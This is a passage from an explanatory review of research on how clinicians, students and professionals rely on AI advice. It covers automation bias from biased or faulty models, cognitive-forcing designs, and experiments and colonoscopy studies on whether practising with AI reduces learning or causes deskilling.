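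*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. The 457 participants, mostly young doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states, read real cases of patients whose lungs were failing. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps, which coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that had most affected the prediction.

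Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how much each kind of help changed that figure.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9 points better | 4.4 points better |
| Biased | 11.3 points worse | 9.1 points worse |

Some of the heatmaps revealed the bias. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. They presumably knew that pneumonia affects the lungs and not the bones, but they also had to realise that a highlighted collarbone meant the model was relying on the wrong thing. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that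 the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

The heatmaps appeared to recover 2.3 points of the accuracy lost because of the biased model, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They may have had no effect or reversed a good part of the loss, but even the largest gain in that range would not have reversed all of it. Written reasons, which the American exemption for some medical software relies on, may work better than heatmaps, but the trial shows that giving clinicians a basis to review doesn't guarantee that they can use it.

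Heatmaps may add little to an AI's prediction, even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

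### Language models and newer trials

Language models usually give fluent reasons for their advice. These reasons might help doctors check the advice, or might make its errors more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to Sánchez, the 44 doctors in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions whenever they liked. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

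The doctors who received faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who received correct ones. So the pattern from radiology extends to language models, and to doctors who know about AI and are free to ignore its advice. All the doctors had been trained, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. No doctors received the same advice without reasons, so it also can't show whether the model's reasons made its errors more persuasive.

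Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises in detail, 50 doctors worked on complex cases with or without the older language model GPT-4. Those with it scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test this.

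Later trials have been more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a second trial by Goh's group, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors also diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources. Doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a 2026 trial that compared pathologists' diagnoses of the same cases with and without an AI system's help. The system displayed a wrong diagnosis in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or about 2 per cent. The pathologists ended up agreeing with it in 93 of those 120, an over-reliance rate of 77.5 per cent.

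This result is less worrying than the mammography experiment's, because in 81 of the 93 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it. Across the trial, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right when the pathologists had the AI. Cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too, so someone who agrees with a wrong output may have reached the same answer without it. An over-reliance rate measures the AI's influence only if the researchers also know what people would have decided alone.

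The trial doesn't rule out harm from the 81 shared errors, because a pathologist who is unsure of a diagnosis may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion if the AI agrees with her. Even so, the pattern is more limited than the early experiments suggested. Clinicians still accept much of the wrong advice they receive, but a system that is nearly always right can correct far more errors than it causes.

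### What reliance leaves out

Most of these experiments infer what people understand from what they do with advice. Suppose the sepsis program wrongly labels a patient as low risk, and three doctors overrule it. Dr Clark knows that the patient's blood pressure and confusion are signs of sepsis. Dr Davis knows that the program does badly on patients with kidney disease. Dr Evans dislikes the program and overrules it whenever he can. All three avoided over-reliance, but only Clark showed that she understands the illness, and only Davis showed that she understands the program.

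People who understand something can also fail this kind of test, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants did when they overlooked the bathrooms. An experimenter could tell these cases apart by asking people why they rejected the advice, then giving them a new case in which that reason no longer applies. Few of the experiments did this. Kaur's group came closest by asking data scientists to describe the charts in their own words. Their answers showed confusion that was not apparent from their confidence ratings.

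The sessions were also short. Bansal's participants spent an average of 13 minutes on the reviews and learned at once whether each answer was right, whereas doctors may use a tool for years and often find out late, or never, that a diagnosis was wrong. Over that time they might learn where the tool fails, or they might stop checking for its mistakes. Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, so the participants never had to question a patient while the AI made suggestions.

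It isn't clear whether higher stakes would lead people to catch more errors or fewer. Higher payments made people in the maze studies more careful, so doctors with real patients might catch more errors than participants in an experiment. But doctors on a busy ward have less time to check, and by the same reasoning, people accept more of the AI's advice when checking is harder.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

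If advice stops people from thinking a case through, one remedy is to make them think first. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing*. For example, a program can require a doctor to enter her own diagnosis before it shows its answer, or make her wait before it shows an explanation.

One of Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments suggests why this might work. The researchers asked 1,000 new participants to estimate the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew that they would get any help. Then they showed each person the model and let them revise their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model with a quantity called the weight of advice:

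weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ meaningfully between people who saw a simple formula and people who saw only the output of a complicated one. But people who saw a formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than those who saw one in the first two experiments, possibly because they had already noticed the odd apartments by the time the formula appeared. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to decide first or to see the model first, so other differences between the experiments could also explain the improvement.

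*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing people an explanation alongside the AI's recommendation. But people liked and trusted the system least in the versions with which they performed best. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing people to think also made them follow correct advice less often. In the sepsis example, this would make Adams more like Brown, which would help if the program were poor but hurt if it were excellent.

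Cognitive forcing helped mainly people with a high "need for cognition", a psychologists' term for enjoying effortful thought. Similarly, when people in the graph experiment solved verbal puzzles, graphs reliably reduced over-reliance only among those who scored high on this trait. A hospital that adopted such a measure might therefore mainly help doctors who were already inclined to check, while slowing down everyone else.

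Doctors may not need to decide first in every case to benefit from AI. Everett's trial tested AI both as a first opinion, before the doctor's own, and as a second opinion, and *AI Consilium* reports that both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, think the order matters less than the kind of help. They argue that most tools for doctors present a conclusion that competes with the doctor's own judgment, then add an explanation to justify it. They would prefer tools that support the doctor's reasoning, for instance by tracking how a patient's condition changes. A child who is getting worse and one who is recovering can have identical readings at a given moment, so a prediction based only on those readings would be the same for both.

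## Experiments that take the AI away after practice

When people accept good advice from AI, their work will look much the same whether they learn a great deal from it or nothing. To measure how practising with AI affects learning, researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without it, then test everyone without it. If the groups are large enough for chance to even out other differences, a gap in the test scores shows that effect.

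Suppose trainee doctors are learning to read heart tracings. During practice, those with an AI tool get 95 per cent of the tracings right and those without it get 70 per cent. The next day, with the tool switched off, those who had used it score 60 per cent and the others score 72 per cent. The trainees who practised with the tool learned less, but a hospital that saw only the practice scores would conclude that the tool had made them better at reading tracings.

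Psychologists call what people can do during practice *performance*, and the lasting change in what they can do *learning*. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes Y for the work a person produces with the tool and defines learning as

ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ is what the person can do alone before using the tool and K₁ is what they can do alone afterwards. Y and ΔK can move in opposite directions. Practice that feels harder, because people have to remember things and correct their own mistakes, often produces more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly. An AI tool that does this work for them could therefore raise Y and lower ΔK.

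### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers, most of whom were professionals or freelancers. All of them used Python, a common programming language, at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that keeps counting while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions to both tasks.

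Then everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the concepts behind Trio, could work out what a piece of code does, and could find errors. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because a web search or an AI tool can easily correct syntax errors. So the quiz came closer to testing understanding than a third programming task would have.

The programmers who had practised with AI scored about 50 per cent on the quiz on average, and those who had practised without it scored 67 per cent. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin also give it as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which would be 15 percentage points. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time.

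The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. During practice, the median programmer without AI ran into three errors and the median programmer with AI only one. Some of these errors were specific to Trio, and fixing them required the same concepts the quiz tested. Shen and Tamkin think this is partly why the group without AI learned more.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

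| What people did with the AI | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
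| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the group without AI, and the 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33 per cent. This doesn't establish that AI does no harm as long as people ask it questions, because people chose how to use the AI, even though chance decided who had it. Someone who was already lost may have kept asking the assistant to fix errors for that reason, and someone who grasped Trio quickly may have had better questions to ask. The 86 per cent also comes from only two people. Comparing the more successful half of one group with the whole of the other is unfair too, because the other group presumably had its own quick and slow learners.

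Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, so programmers with AI could save effort by handing over the work without losing pay. Some later regretted this, calling themselves "lazy" or wishing they had paid more attention to how Trio works.

### Answers and hints

An experiment can give better evidence about how people should use AI if it also randomly assigns the kind of help they get. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in mathematics lessons in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study included nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a large Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions,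 and some without AI.

During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems correctly than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more. On the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI, the first group scored 17 per cent worse than the students who had never had AI. The second group did about as well as them. (This 17 per cent is relative to the other students' score, so the comparable figure for the programmers is 25 per cent.)

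Bastani and colleagues suggest that students tried to use the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but Fan cautions that there may still have been a deficit that the study didn't detect. Teachers also helped design the hints, so the benefit may have come partly from their knowledge of where students go wrong. Students did much better during practice with AI, but ended up no better at mathematics than if they had worked alone. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, adds that the students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

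Taking the AI away may also affect how hard people try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, participants practised fractions, and some had an AI assistant beside each problem that would give them the solution if they typed "answer?", because it had been supplied in advance. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

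In the first experiment, people who had practised with AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had practised without it solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. But the comparison was flawed because the researchers had dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. After all exclusions, 185 of 191 people remained in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the other group, which had probably lost more of its weakest members.

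In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before introducing the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 percentage points: the AI group solved 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent. The AI group skipped 10 per cent and the others 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had practised with AI solved 76 per cent of the final questions and skipped 8 per cent, while the others solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent. The evidence that practising with AI lowered scores is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence that it made people give up is weaker.

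These adults had presumably learned fractions at school, and 15 minutes with a chatbot can't have erased that. They may have had less practice that day. Liu and colleagues also suggest that once people are used to getting an answer in seconds, working one out feels like more effort. The tests came immediately, so either effect might have worn off by the evening.

As with the programmers, the type of help seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. People who had the assistant but said they never used it did best, with 89 per cent. The groups had similar scores before practice, but that test had only three easy problems and may not have measured ability well. The people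 who never used the assistant were probably already good at fractions.

### How long people think before they ask

Someone who thinks about a problem for ten minutes before asking for a hint has done more of the work than someone who asks at once, but a count of requests for help would be one for each. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured this difference using *solo share*, the fraction of the time on a problem that someone works before first asking for help. Someone who spends 90 seconds on a puzzle and first asks for help after 60 has a solo share of about 0.67.

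Their 124 participants put six objects in order using logical clues. They first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes in which some could pay for AI help, then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and cost either 0.1 or 0.18 of the point that a solved puzzle earned. The researchers estimated each person's ability before and after from accuracy and speed. They modelled the expected improvement as

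expected improvement = α₀ + α₁ × (starting ability) + α₂ × (solo share).

Among people who started at the same level, those who worked alone for longer improved more (α₂ = 0.125, 95 per cent interval 0.002 to 0.246). In the model, each extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers at the end. When Wu and colleagues replaced solo share with the number of requests, the estimate was almost exactly zero.

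This fits the idea that skill comes from the thinking people do themselves, but the interval barely excludes zero, and people again chose how long to think. Also, 75 of the 124 participants had a solo share of 1 because they either had no AI or never asked it for help, so the measure partly separates people who used AI from people who didn't.

The price of help was random, so it provides a cleaner test. People with cheap help made about twice as many requests as those with expensive help. From the first stage to the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with easy access to answers reducing learning, but with around 40 people in each group, the differences were too uncertain to show whether it does.

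### When practising with AI helps

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes used the same basic design as Shen and Tamkin but got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half could use AI as well as ordinary sources, and supervisors made sure the other half didn't use AI.

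On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had worked without access to AI averaged 56.3 per cent, and those who had worked with access averaged 7.2 points more. A week later both averages were lower, and the AI group was 3.9 points ahead. These gains are modest, since 7.2 points is about a third of one question on the five-question test. After a week the students also wrote a second essay without AI, in which they had to analyse how ideas were related and support their argument with evidence. Graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 standard deviations higher, which suggests that these students had learned more than isolated facts.

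The two experiments used the same generation of chatbot and the same time limit, so the learners' goals may explain much of the difference. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn the topic and rewarded them for doing well. Students also had to stay for at least 50 minutes, so they gained little by rushing. More than half of the students with access to the AI asked it to explain concepts. Only 9 per cent of those who used it, or roughly seven students, mainly had it do the work. They handed in better essays on the first day, but this advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without AI. Neither team varied its instructions to test whether goals explain the difference. Learning a topic for an essay also differs from learning to write and repair code.

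AI tutors built for teaching have also done well. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, found that college physics students learned significantly more in less time with a custom AI tutor than in a class where students work through problems together. According to the public broadcaster KQED, the tutor encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and used the same activities and feedback notes as the class. Contractor and Reyes point out that comparing a tutor with a class shows its value relative to that class, not relative to studying in the usual way. The result is encouraging for carefully designed tutors but provides little evidence about ordinary chatbots.

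In some of the successful designs, learners do the task themselves. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a mathematics trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, in which a human tutor approved or edited the AI's replies before sending them.

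There is less evidence about practitioners. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* is a review that combined four studies of surgical training on simulators, with 268 participants in total. Experts rated the skills of trainees with AI tutors slightly higher than those of trainees with human instructors, but the reviewers had low certainty in the result.

Law students have also kept some of what they gained with AI. The University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a trial in which about 100 of them summarised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Students who used AI early in the process did better later, even after the researchers took it away, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Perhaps they began the later tasks with a better grasp of the sources. The other group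 did most, but not all, of its work without AI, so the trial compared when students used AI as much as whether they used it.

Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which practising with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The senior lawyers may have known enough to recognise what was good in a draft and reuse it. If so, beginners would be least able to learn from finished work, although they most need to learn.

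The best-known field evidence comes from a company that gave its customer support workers an AI system that suggested replies during chats, based on how the most skilled workers had handled similar problems. The system sometimes failed without warning, leaving workers to manage alone. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during these failures, workers who had been using the system still outperformed those who had never had it. Their advantage was greater if they had used it for longer and had followed its suggestions more closely.

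This looks like the reverse of what happened to the programmers who handed over their work. But support workers meet the same kinds of problem repeatedly, so they have many chances to remember a good reply, while each programmer did two short tasks. The data from the outages also measured how efficiently workers dealt with customers, not how well they understood the problems. A worker may remember that restarting a router fixes a fault without knowing why. The outages were unexpected, but the order in which workers got the system wasn't random.

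How hard people work may matter as well as whether they use AI. In an experiment reported in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues, 2026), people who used an AI assistant intensively did well on the task even if they spent little time on it. On a follow-up exercise, intensive users did substantially better only if they had also worked hard on the original task. Participants again chose how hard to work.

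### Tools designed to protect learning

If asking for answers causes the damage, a designer could make the tool withhold them, as Bastani's hint-giving version did. AI companies now offer similar settings, including ChatGPT's Study Mode and Claude's Learning Mode. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Against Deskilling* that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and that people who want an answer can open another chatbot. Hints and questions also don't help everyone. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which students' odds of revising their work were about three times as high after direct feedback as after prompts that only asked them to reflect.

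Maier's team tried leaving the AI's answers available and showing people how they were using it. In August 2026, they had 704 adults in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then solve six new ones alone. One group practised without AI. The others had an assistant that gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request. After each problem, some of the people with the assistant saw a short message describing how they had used it, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding on the next problems. A chart placed their work on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The message gave no instructions on how much help to ask for, so this approach leaves more to the user than making people decide before they see the AI's answer.

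The messages roughly halved the odds that a person would request the full answer to a given problem (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51). For someone with an even chance of solving a problem, that chance would rise from 50 to about 60 per cent. The average gain was smaller. People with an assistant solved about 60 per cent of the test problems without the messages and about 66 per cent with them, a gain of roughly a third of a problem out of six.

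The gain is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from an odds ratio of 0.98, a tiny loss, to 2.33. It counts as statistically significant because Maier and colleagues had committed in advance to testing only for an improvement. The messages brought people to about the level of the group that had practised without AI, which solved 65 per cent. As with Bastani's hints, the design seems to have prevented a loss without producing a gain over unassisted practice.

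Some participants instead earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, and 1 point if they had asked for the solution. They used the assistant less often but didn't do better on the test. The points were worth no money, so a real reward might have worked better. Participants also tended to ask for less guidance as well as fewer solutions, so they may have missed useful help.

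Access to the assistant alone did no detectable harm in this trial. People who had it without messages or the points system solved 62 per cent of the test problems, compared with 65 per cent for people without AI, but the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a sizeable gain. Fewer than 40 per cent of them ever asked for a full answer, whereas most of Liu's participants with AI mainly wanted answers. Maier and colleagues suspect that having to ask explicitly put some people off. Comparing two different experiments can't show that the default made the difference, but designers might be able to protect learning just by making guidance the default.

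### From an hour to a career

Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour, so its quiz result can't show how AI assistance affects what a programmer learns over a career that may last 40 years. Suppose she learns a quarter less about each new library because an AI assistant helps her with her first task. If she then uses the library every week, she may learn the rest from the errors she runs into and catch up within a year. But if the assistant also fixes those errors, she may never catch up. She may fall further behind, because understanding one library makes the next one easier to learn.

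Few of the trials tested people more than a week after practice. Fan summarises one exception, in which 120 learners studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. This makes it harder to attribute the losses to a temporary drop in effort, but 45 days is still short compared with the time it takes to learn a profession.

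The tools also change faster than researchers can complete a long trial. Bastani's students used GPT-4, and the programmers had to type questions into a chat window. By late 2026, AI agents often completed a day's programming by themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to reduce learning further, because people take even less part in the work. But people in real jobs have stronger reasons to learn than participants who will never use Trio again.

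Records of how people use AI cover far more people and longer periods than trials do, but they have a different weakness, which Fan calls the *stock–formation gap*. Some people use AI to apply a skill they already have, which is part of society's existing stock of skill. Others are still forming the skill. The same person can do both, like an experienced engineer who is learning an unfamiliar library. Companies' usage records cover millions of conversations, mostly with people who already have the skill they need. These records show what people asked for and received, but not what anyone could do alone before or after. In the terms of the earlier equation, they contain Y but neither K₀ nor K₁. Trials measure both, but with at most about a thousand people and usually over a short time.

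Fan therefore thinks nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across society. A company might find that most of its users collaborate with its AI instead of handing tasks over, but a conversation that looks like collaboration may still leave the person unable to do the task without it.

A few large education datasets include tests of ability. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses data from a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Fan reports that students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI can easily do for them. Their scores on later tests fell when the tests were supervised and rose when they were not. This suggests that students were learning less and using AI to answer the unsupervised questions.

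PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* describes a study that reached similar conclusions from monthly closed-book exams at nine Chinese secondary schools. The researchers used a survey to find out when pupils had started using AI. Pupils may have turned to it because they were already struggling, which would make it look more harmful than it is. Both studies also concern school subjects, and teenagers may be more willing to neglect algebra homework than junior doctors are to neglect skills their patients depend on.

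Fan proposes that researchers, with people's consent, link their everyday AI use to separate tests without AI, including tests on new problems and after a delay. The researchers would randomly vary whether the AI gave answers, hints, feedback or an assessment of the person's own attempt. An employer could do this with new staff for a year or two, but it is unlikely to keep a randomly chosen half of its staff away from AI for a whole career. Evidence about longer periods will therefore have to come largely from workplace records, such as those of colonoscopies before and after AI detectors were introduced.

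## Skill before and after AI in hospitals and offices

Some of the best workplace evidence on whether experienced professionals lose skill after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors perform the examination often and record what they find, and a clinic can switch off its AI detector for a day to see how well they do without it.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the lining of the large bowel for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer unless the doctor removes them. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. European and American professional societies set a minimum rate of 25 per cent for screening.

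*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) explains why a doctor's detection rate matters to patients. Second examinations done directly after the first show that the first missed about 26 per cent of adenomas. Among 136 doctors in one large study, detection rates ranged from 7.4 to 52.5 per cent. Patients of doctors in the top fifth were 48 per cent less likely to develop a cancer before their next examination than patients of doctors in the bottom fifth. Each additional percentage point in the detection rate was associated with a risk about 3 per cent lower.

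While AI detectors are on, they raise the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Across 44 randomised trials, the share rose from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent on average. Most of the additional growths found are small and rarely become cancer, and it is still uncertain whether the detectors prevent any cancers.

### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied the records of four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the detector came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the detector arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at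 each centre after it arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they began using an AI detector, endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89). If the usual relation between adenoma detection and later cancer held here, a lasting fall of six points would raise the risk of a later cancer by about a fifth.

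When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was below the 28.4 per cent from before they had a detector, but the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas and the detector made up for part of the loss. They add that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI if the doctors in the comparison groups were also using it on other days.

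But a change in the patients could also have lowered detection both on days with AI and on days without it. After the detector arrived, the dates with AI were chosen at random, so the comparison between the two kinds of day is strong. The comparison between autumn and winter is weaker because anything else that changed at the centres could have affected it.

### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a busier schedule may have left the doctors tired or short of time.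 But some of the extra patients took places left by screening patients, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study.

The suspension may also have changed the mix of patients, a major concern for the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which, as Budzyń and colleagues point out, should have raised the detection rate. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were at least 60 barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. But researchers can adjust only for what was recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of these patients.

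Zhou also notes that the study doesn't report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends looking while drawing the camera back. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. With those times, they could have told whether the doctors had started to hurry or were looking for just as long but seeing less.

The study's other outcomes are less worrying. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The average for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, was 0.062 before and 0.063 after. So the doctors may have missed mostly small growths, which would mean less harm to patients than the overall rate suggests. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the data are also consistent with a drop of nearly half in the number found.

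Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. At one of them it dropped 12.1 points from 39.7 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues say this could be regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, even if nothing has changed. That could explain why detection fell most at these two centres, but it explains less convincingly why it fell at all four.

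The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The Polish researchers replied that their study was "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials that pay careful attention to changes over time. They also agreed with another letter that the loss might be greater for sessile serrated lesions, hard-to-see growths that their detection rate didn't count. Sánchez similarly concludes that the evidence that relying on AI impairs doctors doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

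### Thirteen doctors in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had a detector, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The doctors aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Before the study, seven had done between 100 and 1,000, and six had done more than 1,000. The analysis covered 5,013 colonoscopies performed between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

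The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp she judged to be at least 5 millimetres across. They used this instead of the adenoma detection rate, which requires a laboratory to confirm that a polyp is an adenoma.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |
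| Experienced | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |

The detector helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84). When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, they found almost no change between the first and last phases, with an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). Without this allowance, the group appears to have kept more than half of the gain after the detector was turned off. But the three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies in the first phase and only 56 of 476 in the last, which would have raised the group's average even if nobody had improved.

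For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Three of them found polyps more often after using AI than before, and three found them less often.

No group of doctors worked without AI throughout, so the study can't show how the 13 would have done without it. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came an average of 17 months after their first. If they would otherwise have improved with practice, their flat results could hide some harm from the detector. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that time could have affected the results. They also cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped changing after the first 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors might not have improved with practice.

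A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists for three years after a detector arrived and found that their detection without it did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls the result "a reassuring signal". But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years of practice could also have changed the doctors' skill.

### How far the studies disagree

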